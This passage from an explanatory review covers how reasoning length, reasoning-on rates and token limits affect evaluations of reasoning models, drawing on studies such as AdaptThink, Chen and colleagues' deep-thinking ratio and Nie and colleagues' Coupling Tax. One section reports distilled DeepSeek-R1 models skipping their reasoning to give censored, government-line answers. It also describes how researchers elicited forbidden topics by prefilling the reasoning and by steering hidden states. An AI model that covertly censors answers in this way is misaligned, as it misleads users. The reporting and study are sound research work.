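The rest of the study supports the opposing view. Length correlated positively with human response times on every task at every effort setting, with coefficients between 0.24 and 0.91. Hu and Wang also compared easier and harder sums, such as those without and with carrying, or with two and three numbers. Reasoning was longer for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning length showed the same pattern.

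A fixed habit of writing long answers can't explain differences this fine. Hu and Wang suggest instead that training teaches the model which problems are difficult, and that the model applies this at every effort setting. If so, length can result from training and still be a useful measure of difficulty. The evaluator then has to check whether the test questions are similar enough to the ones the model was trained on.

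Their result may not extend beyond short tasks. A simple sum takes so few tokens that an upper limit hardly matters, whereas a competition problem may take tens of thousands. On harder material, the effort setting affects not just how much the model writes but what a long response indicates. Chen and colleagues correlated length with accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings, using three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

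| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −0.17 | −0.68 | −0.76 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.50 | −0.37 | −0.96 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.87 | −0.79 | −0.97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.68 | −0.34 | −0.97 |

Longer responses were less accurate on all four benchmarks at high effort, but more accurate on three of them at low effort. The model and the questions were the same, so an evaluator who learned to distrust long responses at high effort would distrust the more accurate ones on those three benchmarks at low effort. A plausible explanation is that the model often stops too early at low effort, so its longer runs are the ones with enough reasoning to reach the answer, while at high effort it has plenty of room and its longest runs are the ones where its reasoning went wrong.

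The exact coefficients are less reliable than the change of sign. Chen and colleagues calculated each coefficient by sorting the responses into five equal groups by length, then correlating length with average accuracy across the five groups. Averaging within groups removes most of the scatter between individual responses, so a coefficient of −0.97 doesn't mean that length nearly determines whether an answer is right. The groups also mix different questions, so the pooling problem applies here too.

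### Measures proposed to replace length

If token count depends so heavily on training and settings, a better measure might be based on what the model does while it produces the tokens. Researchers have proposed several such measures, which differ widely in the access to the model they require.

#### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues' replacement is based on the model's internal computation at each token. A language model has a stack of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply the same matrix after earlier layers to get provisional predictions and see at which layer the prediction settles.

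Let p(t, k) be the prediction for token t after layer k, and let K be the number of layers. The calculation has three steps:

D(t, k) = Jensen–Shannon divergence between p(t, k) and p(t, K)

c(t) = the first layer k at which D(t, k) ≤ 0.5

deep-thinking ratio = share of tokens for which c(t) ≥ 0.85 × K, rounded up

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so a token counts as "deep-thinking" if its prediction first comes close to the final one at layer 31 or later. In an example from the study, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. This fits the idea that late settling indicates work, but the ratio doesn't measure work directly.

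The researchers tested eight model configurations on the four benchmarks, with 25 responses per question. The ratio's correlation with accuracy, calculated with the same five-group method, averaged 0.687, and token count's averaged −0.594. Comparing these numbers with their signs would be misleading, because an evaluator could prefer shorter responses and get a correlation of 0.594. The best confidence measure the researchers tried reached 0.605.

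Most of the ratio's remaining advantage comes from one configuration, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where longer responses were usually better. Without it, the other 28 published results average 0.75 for preferring shorter responses and 0.68 for the deep-thinking ratio. The ratio's strength may instead be that it keeps the same sign when the effort setting changes. It was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of configuration and benchmark.

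The ratio also depends on length, since its denominator is the total number of tokens. For one AIME problem, Chen and colleagues give a wrong response of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9% and a right one of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%. These percentages correspond to about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens in the wrong response and 710 in the right one. The wrong response has more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens, but its ratio is lower because it is more than seven times as long.

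For the same reason, researchers can't use the ratio to compare effort settings. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell as effort rose, even though accuracy improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that high effort spreads the computation over more tokens, and they caution against direct comparisons between models or modes. The results also depend on the formula. When they replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025 changed from 0.87 to −0.70.

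Selecting among answers to the same question avoids the problem of pooling. The researchers generated 48 responses to each question and kept the half with the highest ratios. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, a majority vote among those scored 94.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 92.7% for all 48 and 87.3% for the shortest half. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain over the full vote is less than one problem. In another comparison, they report 90.0% for the full vote.

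Calculating the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response worked about as well as using the whole response and cut the cost roughly in half. This suggests that the ratio may detect a promising start rather than the amount of work in the reasoning as a whole.

Calculating the ratio requires the hidden states from every layer. Researchers can get these from models they run themselves, but not from a service that returns only text and token counts.

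#### The failed-step fraction

A measure based on the written reasoning needs less access. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, suspected that long reasoning often goes with wrong answers because it contains more abandoned attempts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of steps and mark those that belonged to an abandoned branch. The measure is then:

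failed-step fraction = number of failed steps / number of all steps

A trace with 20 steps, five of them in an abandoned attempt, has a failed-step fraction of 0.25 whether it takes 2,000 tokens or 20,000. A step counts as failed only if the model abandoned it, so a trace that ends in a wrong answer can have a fraction of zero if the model didn't detect its mistake.

Feng and colleagues collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. They subtracted each question's average from trace length, failed-step fraction and accuracy, so that differences in difficulty couldn't produce a correlation. Shorter traces were still more accurate for most models. The failed-step fraction correlated significantly with accuracy for all ten models on both sets of questions.

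The researchers then used each measure to choose one answer out of 64. On AIME 2025, choosing the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction beat a random choice by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing the shortest trace also helped most models, but generally less.

To test whether abandoned attempts cause errors, the researchers edited traces that ended in wrong answers. They cut each trace off just after an abandoned branch, then had the model continue it eight times, either with the branch left in or with it removed. At the last abandoned branch, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in 9.7% of continuations with the branch left in and 23.8% with it removed. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 16.5% and 27.3%. Replacing the branch with a short summary preserved most of the gain in both models.

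This is good evidence that an abandoned attempt can continue to mislead a model after the model has backtracked. The reason is less clear, because all the traces had ended in failure, and removing any stretch might have helped by letting the model restart from an earlier point. Removing an equally long stretch of successful steps would have shown how much of the gain comes from restarting alone.

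If Feng and colleagues are right, length predicts errors because failed attempts make traces longer. A wordy model would then write long traces without being less reliable, and the failed-step fraction would distinguish it from a model that makes many failed attempts.

The measure needs the complete reasoning text and a second model to annotate it, so it can't be used where a provider returns only a summary or a token count. It also relies on the annotator recognising abandoned attempts, and on the written steps reflecting what the reasoning model does. Feng and colleagues assume that the steps do reflect this and leave it to others to test. The maze model that solved 99.5% of its mazes with invalid traces shows that the assumption can fail, since a diagram of its traces would have described searches of mazes it wasn't solving.

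#### Hidden-state measures adjusted for length

Other researchers track how the hidden state changes from one token to the next. Chen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Vilas and colleagues, who used these changes over a trace to predict whether the answer would be right. One could, for example, measure the total change by adding up the distances between successive hidden states.

A total like this rises with every extra token, so it may just be another way of measuring length. Dividing by the number of tokens helps only if the distance per token stays constant. A more careful adjustment first estimates how the measure M depends on length across many responses:

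M(i) = a + b × log L(i) + u(i)

L(i) is again the number of reasoning tokens in response i. The first two terms give the value of M expected for a response of that length, and u(i) is the actual value minus the expected one. If u(i) predicts errors, the hidden states contain information that the token count doesn't.

The adjustment can also remove too much. If difficulty makes a model both write more and move further per token, subtracting everything that length predicts will subtract part of the effect of difficulty. Even if the prediction succeeds, the movement could represent deliberation, or just a change of topic or language that happens to accompany errors. Researchers would still have to compare runs of the same question to rule out differences between questions. Like the deep-thinking ratio, these measures require access to the model's internal states, so an evaluator who receives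 only a token count has to work with length.

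## The case for reading whether a model reasons at all

A token count also shows whether a model reasoned at all. When a model can skip reasoning, the questions where it does so may have something in common. Unlike reasoning length, the reasoning-on rate isn't affected by wordiness.

The meaning of a skipped reasoning block depends on why the model skipped it. Some developers train models to skip reasoning where it adds little accuracy. But DeepSeek's R1 models often skip it on political topics that are sensitive in China, even though those questions aren't especially easy.

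### Models trained to choose

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to decide for each question whether to reason. They first had the larger model answer the MATH-500 problems 16 times with reasoning and 16 times with an empty reasoning block they had inserted. Accuracy was about the same either way on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels.

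Their training therefore aims for as many responses without reasoning as possible, on condition that accuracy doesn't fall below the original model's. In practice, each response earns a reward:

reward = δ × S + C − A

S is 1 if the model skips reasoning and 0 if it reasons. C is again the answer's score, 1 or 0, and A is the original model's accuracy on that question. δ is the bonus for skipping, which the researchers set at 0.05 in their main experiments. Training makes skipping more likely on a question only if accuracy without reasoning, plus δ, exceeds both A and accuracy with reasoning.

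If a model gets a question right 95% of the time without reasoning and 97% of the time with it, training favours skipping the reasoning, because 0.95 plus the 0.05 bonus for skipping is more than 0.97. If the figures are 60% and 80%, training favours reasoning. If they are 1% and 3%, it favours skipping again. Zhang and colleagues describe the skipped problems as simple, but the formula rewards skipping wherever reasoning raises accuracy by less than five percentage points, including on questions the model almost never gets right.

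The original models always reasoned, so they would never have learned to skip reasoning on their own. The researchers forced half of the training responses to skip it and the other half to include it. Without this step, the model learned only from responses with reasoning. A reasoning-on rate of 100% may therefore mean only that a model never learned to skip reasoning.

The table compares the trained models' reasoning-on rates with the benefit of reasoning, measured as the original model's accuracy with reasoning minus its accuracy with an empty block. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

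| Questions | Benefit, 7B (points) | Reasoning-on rate, 7B | Benefit, 1.5B (points) | Reasoning-on rate, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.8 | 0.4% | 9.2 | 13.1% |
| MATH-500 | 9.6 | 23.4% | 13.4 | 23.2% |
| MMLU | 12.2 | 83.6% | 15.1 | 83.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.3 | 93.7% | 15.4 | 59.6% |

On the three mathematics sets, both models reasoned more often as the problems got harder. Within MATH-500, they mostly skipped reasoning at the easiest level and used it more at each higher level. Across all four sets, the larger model also reasoned more often where reasoning helped more, as the training objective was designed to encourage.

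MMLU fits less well, because both models reasoned on it more than three times as often as on MATH-500, although reasoning helped about as much on both. The training problems were all mathematics, so the models may have reverted to reasoning by default when a question looked unfamiliar. If so, a high reasoning rate can mean that the questions are unlike the training data, which is also how the sceptics explain long reasoning.

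A different training method can reverse the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on correct responses from whichever mode succeeded more often on each problem. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model reasoned most often on GSM8K, the easiest of the three benchmarks. It reasoned on 91.2% of problems there, compared with 66.6% on MATH-500 and 79.0% on AIME 2024.

The rate also depends on δ, the bonus for skipping reasoning, much as length depends on the penalty λ. The smaller AdaptThink model reasoned on 99.8% of its AIME attempts with no bonus and on 16.5% with a bonus of 0.1. Raising the bonus from 0.05 to 0.075 should have made reasoning rarer, but on GSM8K the rate rose from 13.1% to 28.2%, presumably because separate training runs turn out differently. An evaluator can compare one model's rates across groups of questions, but can learn little from a rate of 60%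 without knowing how that model was rewarded.

### Asking the model to decide

A model without this training can still be prompted to choose whether to reason. *Think or Not?* (2025) tested a procedure called Gated Think, in which the model first judges whether a question needs deep reasoning, then either reasons or answers directly. The instructions list signs that a question needs it, such as several steps of inference, a need for rigorous mathematical justification, or more than one plausible strategy.

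Alibaba's QwQ-32B chose to reason on 86.7% of the AIME 2025 problems but only 0.9% of CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. The 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 chose to reason on 76.7% and 2.2%. These rates reflect each model's assessment of the question when prompted. The study also tested a rule that limits how long a model reasons by stopping it once its probabilities for the possible answers are concentrated enough, but that rule didn't produce these percentages.

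Token counts on GSM8K suggest that at least the distilled R1 model judged the difficulty of problems and did not just recognise the subject, even though the instructions mention mathematics. It averaged 719 tokens per response when it always reasoned, 253 when it answered directly, and 297 when it could choose whether to reason. It must have answered most of these easy mathematics problems directly.

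The model chose less well on MuSR, a set of multistep reasoning problems. Always reasoning raised accuracy from 44.7% to 50.8%, but letting the model choose when to reason raised it only to 46.3%. The model evidently skipped reasoning on many problems where it would have helped. A low reasoning rate under this procedure reflects the model's estimate that the questions are easy, which can be wrong.

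The choice between reasoning and answering directly may have made little difference to what QwQ-32B did. The researchers produced direct answers by filling the reasoning block with a statement that the question was simple. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B still wrote 13,291 tokens on average, compared with 14,596 in its normal mode, and its accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 68.0%. It probably reasoned in the answer instead. The distilled R1 model's average fell much further, from 9,528 tokens to 2,322.

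### Keywords as a sign of reasoning

If a model can reason outside the block, an evaluator might look at the wording of its responses instead. In *Ada-R1*, Luo, He and colleagues (2025) measure a "thinking ratio", the share of responses that contain words such as "wait" or "recheck". They built their model by averaging the parameters of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one, then trained it to prefer long reasoning only where it raised accuracy by more than a set margin.

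The ratio was 0.98 for the original long-reasoning model, 0.06 for the merged model before further training, and 0.28 afterwards. In the final model, it rose with the difficulty of the MATH problems. This agrees with AdaptThink's result, but the two rates measure different things. Luo and colleagues count any response without the keywords as "non-thinking", however long it is, even if it works through the problem in ten plain steps.

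Zhang and colleagues also searched for words like these to check whether their models reasoned covertly after skipping the reasoning block. After training, 4.2% of the larger model's responses without a reasoning block contained such words, up from 0.9% when the researchers forced the original model to skip the block. For the smaller model, the share was 7.9%, slightly lower than before training. Covert reasoning of this kind was therefore uncommon, although a keyword search would miss reasoning written in other words.

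Luo and colleagues also examined when the model selects a mode. They took its hidden state at the end of each of 500 training problems, before it had written anything, and plotted these states in two dimensions. Problems that called for long reasoning were partly separated from the rest, more so than in the original model. This suggests that the model classifies the type of question and selects a mode immediately, though the selection could also depend on the topic.

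### Empty reasoning blocks in DeepSeek-R1

Two 2025 studies found that distilled R1 models often open and immediately close the reasoning block when a question touches on politics that are sensitive in China. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, gave three sets of prompts to versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters:

- 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general collection of everyday requests
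- 513 harmful requests from three safety benchmarks
- 1,455 sensitive prompts from two collections of questions that their compilers expected the Chinese Communist Party to object to

They counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of a list of typical phrases after the reasoning block.

| Prompts | No reasoning, 1.5B | No reasoning, 7B | No reasoning, 32B | Refused, 32B | Refused without reasoning, 32B |
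|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Harmful | 2.0% | 5.1% | 2.9% | 25.7% | 2.5% |
| Sensitive | 59.8% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 43.6% | 41.6% |

The difference is far too large to be chance, and none of the AUROCs for length came with so sharp a contrast between groups of prompts. The reasoning-on rate also separates two kinds of refusal that a refusal rate would lump together. The 32-billion-parameter model reasoned before about 90% of its refusals of harmful requests, but before only 5% of its refusals of sensitive prompts.

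The smallest model gave neither reasoning nor a refusal phrase in 35% of its responses to sensitive prompts, the middle one in 44% and the largest in 33%. (Cyberey and Evans report more than 44% of responses to sensitive prompts, but their counts support that figure only as a share of the responses that skipped reasoning.) In their examples, these answers follow the Chinese government's position, often on questions of sovereignty. An evaluator who searched only for refusal phrases would have recorded all of these responses as normal answers.

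The choice of prompts probably makes the effect look more general than it is. One of the sensitive collections was filtered to keep questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, and the distilled models in this study descend from Qwen. The comparison groups also contain no matching questions about politics in other countries, so the study can't show how much of the effect is specific to Chinese politics and how much applies to contested political questions in general.

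When sensitive prompts are rare, an empty reasoning block is also weak evidence that a particular prompt is sensitive. If 100 of 10,000 questions were sensitive and the rest harmless, then at the 32-billion-parameter model's rates, about 75 sensitive questions and 158 harmless ones would get no reasoning. Only about a third of the empty blocks would come from sensitive questions. The rate of empty blocks is therefore better for comparing topics than for flagging individual responses.

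#### How well an empty block predicts refusal

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 built on Meta's Llama. The researchers wanted to list the topics a model refuses without having to know those topics in advance. Their program starts the model's reasoning with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", collects the topics the model adds, tests whether the model really refuses them, and uses them to search for more.

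From this search they took a balanced set of 150 refusals and 150 non-refusals. The reasoning block was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with an empty block were refusals. That works out at 144 refusals and 96 non-refusals without reasoning. Of the 60 responses with reasoning, only about six were refusals. In this set, reasoning was good evidence that the model would answer, but an empty block did not reliably indicate a refusal.

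Rager and colleagues read the other responses without reasoning and found short answers to harmless questions and longer ones that followed the Chinese government's line. The political answers are consistent with the model having memorised what to say. The harmless ones could be explained more simply, for example by training examples in which brief answers had no reasoning. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish refusals a developer intended from those the model generalised from its training data.

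Perplexity had fine-tuned this R1 model to remove the political censorship. In their study, the fine-tuned model refused none of ten topic groups at full precision, but refused all ten after quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. In the researchers' example about Tiananmen Square, the full-precision model reasoned and answered, while the quantized one left its reasoning block empty and declined. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version but was serving the quantized one, a problem it had fixed by April 2025. Running a fixed set of prompts on the deployed model and watching for a drop in the reasoning-on rate could reveal a switch like this.

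#### Does skipping reasoning cause the refusal?

Rager and colleagues tested this by forcing an empty reasoning block on 100 harmless questions the model normally answered. The model refused three of them, including one about types of tea and their origins. Skipping reasoning is therefore far from enough to make the model refuse. The empty block marks a kind of response the model has learned for certain topics.

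They also looked for a weaker effect in the model's scores for its next token. At the start of the answer, they subtracted the score for "Okay" from the score for "Sorry", once after an empty block and once after normal reasoning. The first difference was on average 3.43 times the second, which they interpret as a push towards refusal. That interpretation holds only if "Sorry" had the higher score after normal reasoning. If "Okay" scored higher, as one might expect on harmless questions, the same ratio would mean that the empty block made "Sorry" even less likely relative to "Okay".

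Tests on harmless questions also don't show what happens on questions the model already tends to refuse, where skipping reasoning might matter more. In another example, the researchers began the model's reasoning about Tiananmen Square with "I know that", and the model went on to describe the protests. But those words encourage an answer as well as starting the reasoning.

Cyberey and Evans intervened on the hidden states instead. After the tag that opens its reasoning block, the 7-billion-parameter model tends to write either a double line break and then close the block, or a single line break and then reason. They found a direction in the hidden states that tracks this choice, and pushing the states along it made reasoning more or less likely. With a push towards reasoning, the model listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square protests are taboo, and with a stronger push, it described Taiwan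 as an independent nation. The model had clearly learned more than its usual answers showed. However, they applied the push to every token of the response, so it could have changed the answers directly rather than through the reasoning.

### Forcing the block open

DeepSeek says in its instructions for the R1 models that they tend to skip reasoning on "certain queries" and that this can harm performance. It recommends starting every response with the opening tag and a single line break. This works because the single line break replaces the double one, which Cyberey and Evans found leads to an empty block.

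This advice is sensible for an evaluator who wants to know how well the model can do, but it also erases the signal. With the block forced open, the reasoning-on rate should be close to 100% on both harmless and sensitive prompts, and the contrast that Cyberey and Evans found would disappear from the data. The rate would then reflect the harness rather than the model. Some effort settings and prompt wordings can have the same effect.

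A cleaner causal test would use the same line break on the sensitive prompts and compare refusal rates with and without it, since a line break, unlike "I know that", doesn't suggest an answer. If refusals became much rarer, that would indicate that skipping reasoning helps cause them. If the model reasoned and then refused just as often, the empty block would be a sign of refusal but not a cause.

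DeepSeek states that users no longer need to force the reasoning block open for the later R1-0528, but this doesn't show that the model reasons on every prompt. An evaluator who follows the instructions for each version would force reasoning in the older model but not in the newer one, so a difference between their reasoning-on rates could come entirely from the forced opening.

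## What a token limit does to scores and measured lengths

A harness can distort these numbers by stopping a model before it has finished, as well as by forcing the reasoning block open. When a token limit cuts responses short, the score depends partly on how much the model writes, and the recorded lengths depend partly on the limit. An evaluator can easily mistake either effect for a property of the model.

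### The score under a limit

With a token limit b, each run either finishes or reaches the limit first. Let F(b) be the share of runs that finish, so that the truncation rate is 1 − F(b). The score is then a weighted average:

accuracy under limit b = F(b) × accuracy of finished runs + (1 − F(b)) × accuracy of cut-off runs

For any model and any test, the score under a token limit is the average of the accuracy on finished runs and the accuracy on cut-off runs, weighted by each group's share of the runs. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, used this to explain why switching reasoning on can lower a score. They gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 GSM8K problems with a limit of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together. The model finished 37.4% of the runs, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the runs that the limit cut off, 31.8% were right, so the score was 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 ×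 31.8%, or 56.9%.

With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% under the same limit and used 152 tokens on average. The two modes scored about the same at a limit of 2,048 tokens, but an evaluator who ran only the first comparison would conclude that reasoning lowers the model's score on grade-school mathematics by 36 points.

The score also depends on how the harness handles cut-off runs. When Nie and colleagues' scorer found no marked answer, it used the last number in the text, which was sometimes right. They report that the score would drop below 6% without this fallback, and attribute the drop to the cut-off runs. Those runs can't explain the whole drop, because the finished runs alone contribute 37 points. Only 6.1% of all responses contained a marked final answer, so the scorer must have used the last number in most of the finished runs too.

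A token limit can make a better model score lower than a weaker one. Suppose that without a limit, model A would get 90% of a test right and model B would get 70%. Under the test's limit, B finishes every run and scores 70%. A finishes 60% of its runs and gets 95% of those right. The harness marks the rest wrong, though most of them would have ended in right answers. A therefore scores 0.60 × 95%, or 57%, which is 13 points below B.

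Nie and colleagues found that with reasoning on and a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4%, far below Qwen3-8B's 56.9%, although it scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B with reasoning off. Only 0.7% of its runs finished within the limit. The researchers conclude that the limit hurts larger models more, but their results suggest that the difference comes from the model's generation instead. Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.5%, lower than Qwen3.5-27B, and Qwen3-32B, from the same generation as Qwen3-8B, scored 60.0% on a sample of 120 problems.

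Short limits also affect models that aren't reasoning. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning off and changed only the limit:

| Token limit | Truncation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Nie and colleagues tested the same model on the same problems, also with reasoning off, and a limit of 256 tokens cut off only 11.2% of runs. Accuracy was 87.5%. The model wrote less in their test, perhaps because the prompt was different. Two evaluators can therefore report the same limit but have very different truncation rates.

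#### Limits and difficulty

A limit that suits one set of questions may be too short for another. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off fewer than 1% of runs on MATH-500 for all eight models, but between 6.8% and 11.4% of the reasoning models' runs on AIME. A single truncation rate for the whole study would have hidden this difference.

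Truncation can also make some questions look harder than they are. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes an experiment that gave GPT-5 binary addition problems of increasing size at medium effort. Depending on the input format, between 3% and 25% of the responses used up the limit, and the researchers marked these wrong. This happened most often at intermediate sizes, so in three of the four formats accuracy didn't change steadily with size. Leaving out the cut-off responses would have raised accuracy at those sizes by up to 0.58, where 1 is a perfect score. (A dispute about puzzle experiments, covered in the next section, turns partly on the same problem.)

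In Nie and colleagues' results on MATH-500, raising the token limit from 512 to 2,048 widened the measured gap between the easiest and hardest problems from 9 points to 60. Qwen3-8B with reasoning solved 11.6% of the easiest problems and 2.2% of the hardest at 512 tokens, and 81.4% and 21.6% at 2,048. Part of the gap at 2,048 tokens is probably also due to the limit, because the hardest problems need the most tokens.

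### What happens to the recorded lengths

Suppose three runs would use 2,000, 6,000 and 40,000 tokens without a limit, an average of 16,000. Under a limit of 8,000, the harness records the longest run as 8,000 tokens, and the average falls to 5,333. If the evaluator drops that run, the average is 4,000. Both averages badly understate how much the model would write on these questions.

The limit can also hide a change between two versions of a model. Suppose a new version writes twice as much on every question, so that the natural lengths are 4,000, 12,000 and 80,000 tokens. Under the same limit, the recorded average rises by only a quarter, from 5,333 to 6,667. If the evaluator drops the cut-off runs, only the 4,000-token run remains for the new version, and the average is 4,000 tokens for both versions.

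The limit distorts the median less. For the first version, the median is 6,000 tokens with or without the limit, because the middle run finished. The median stays correct as long as the limit cuts off fewer than half the runs and the evaluator keeps the cut-off runs in the data. In the second version, the limit cuts off two of the three runs, so the recorded median is 8,000 tokens instead of the true 12,000.

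Statisticians call a cut-off length right-censored, meaning they know only that the true value is above some number. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies medical researchers' methods to language models, with tokens in place of time.

Three runs of Qwen3-8B on one question show how a token limit can affect scores. The question asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One run gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made a division error, rejected 97, and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit. A harness that marks the unfinished run wrong gives it the same score as the run that answered 353, though it might have found 97 with more tokens.

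Jiang and colleagues therefore use three outcomes instead of two. Let R(b) be the probability that a run has finished with a right answer by b tokens, W(b) the probability that it has finished with a wrong one, and U(b) the probability that it is unfinished. Then:

R(b) + W(b) + U(b) = 1

accuracy of finished runs = R(b) / (R(b) + W(b))

Raising the limit moves runs out of U(b) and into R(b) or W(b), so the accuracy of finished runs is measured on a different group of runs at each limit. Jiang and colleagues' statistical model estimates all three probabilities for new questions, but only at limits up to the one used to collect the data. A run cut off at 4,096 tokens might have ended at 4,200 or gone on indefinitely, and the only way to find out is to let it continue.

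#### How a limit links length to error

Marking cut-off runs wrong creates a link between length and error, because these runs are always the longest in the data. Suppose a model's natural length is unrelated to whether its answer is right. Of 100 runs, 80 finish, 64 with right answers and 16 with wrong ones. The limit cuts off the other 20, and the harness marks them wrong.

There are now 36 wrong answers and 64 right ones, which makes 2,304 pairs. In 1,280 of these, the wrong answer is a cut-off run, so it is always longer than the right one. In the other 1,024, it is longer half the time by chance. The AUROC is (1,280 + 512)/2,304, or 0.78, and the limit alone raises it above the 0.5 expected by chance.

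In general, if q is the share of wrong answers that are cut-off runs:

AUROC with cut-off runs = q + (1 − q) × AUROC among finished runs

In the example, q is 20/36, or 0.56. The formula assumes the harness marks every cut-off run wrong. Excluding those runs returns the example's AUROC to 0.5. In other cases, excluding them would discard real evidence, since a model's longest runs may be the ones where its reasoning has failed. An evaluator who reports the AUROC with and without the cut-off runs at least shows how much of it depends on the limit.

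### How the limit changes a ranking

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models under seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, in 56,476 runs. The table shows the leading model and its accuracy at three of the limits. Every run cut off by the limit is counted as wrong.

| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
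| GSM8K | Llama-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS-20B, 92.3% | GPT-OSS-20B, 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS-20B, 70.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Llama-3 8B, 7.1% | Llama-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS-20B, 51.0% |

Some of these leads are too small to mean much. On GPQA-Diamond at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B was only one point ahead of Llama-3.3 70B. Other reversals are large. On GSM8K, Qwen-3 32B scored 34 points below Llama-3 8B at 256 tokens (7.7% against 41.7%) but 24.5 points above it at 4,096 (91.5% against 67.0%).

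Both rankings are valid. A company limited to 256 tokens per answer should prefer the model that does best at that limit, but that ranking is not evidence of which model could solve more problems with enough tokens.

#### Three ways of scoring

Even 4,096 tokens was far too few for one of the models. On GPQA-Diamond, the limit still cut off 59.7% of Qwen-3 32B's runs, compared with 0.5% of Llama-3.3 70B's. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore scored the results in three ways:

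- on all questions, with cut-off runs marked wrong
- on the questions that each model finished
- on the questions that all four models finished

Scoring each model only on the questions it finished within the token limit favours wordy models. Models tend to write more on harder questions, so the questions they finish tend to be easier. Qwen-3 32B would be scored on about 80 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, probably the easiest ones for it, while Llama-3.3 70B would be scored on nearly all of them.

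Scoring only the questions that all four models finished gives every model the same test, but an easier one than the full set. On GPQA-Diamond, 71 questions remained. GPT-OSS-20B got 85.9% of these right, compared with 51.0% of the full set. That is about 61 of the 71, but only 40 of the other 127, or 31%. Some of its misses may have been runs that were cut off, but the 71 were clearly not typical. Which questions remain depends largely on the wordiest model, so adding that model to a comparison changes the scores of all the others.

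Whether a benchmark scores all questions or only those that every model finished can also change which model ranks first. On MATH-500 with a 4,096-token limit, GPT-OSS-20B led on all questions because it finished more often, while Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7% on the questions that all four models finished.

None of the three methods shows what the cut-off runs would have answered. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen-3 32B got about 46 of the 71 shared questions right. Without a limit, its accuracy would be 23% if it missed all the other questions and 87% if it got them all right. The actual figure is presumably well inside this range, but it can't be determined from the data.

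To check quickly whether truncation matters, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes multiplying the truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between finished and cut-off runs. For Qwen3-8B in *The Coupling Tax*, this gives 0.626 × 67.2, or 42 points, which is the difference between the model's overall score and its score on finished runs. A result near zero suggests the limit did little harm. The product is an upper bound on the harm only if the cut-off runs would have done no better than the finished ones if allowed to finish, which is usually a safe assumption.

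#### Can a larger limit make a finished answer worse?

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report 1,193 pairs of finished responses in which a model was right under a lower limit and wrong under a higher one, which they call overthinking. But this kind of limit doesn't change what a model writes before reaching it. They ran the models at temperature 0, so a response that finishes in 300 tokens should be identical under limits of 512 and 4,096.

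More likely, the servers didn't reproduce the text exactly. The researchers used more than one hosting company for two of the models, and even a single server's output can vary. Verma found that changing one component of the serving software altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. The 1,193 pairs are better evidence of this noise than of harm from longer reasoning.

### Larger limits

The most direct remedy is to raise the limit. Verma recommends trying larger limits on a separate sample of questions until almost no runs reach the limit and the score stops rising. In his GSM8K test, raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens added only 1.14 points, so an even larger limit could hardly have helped.

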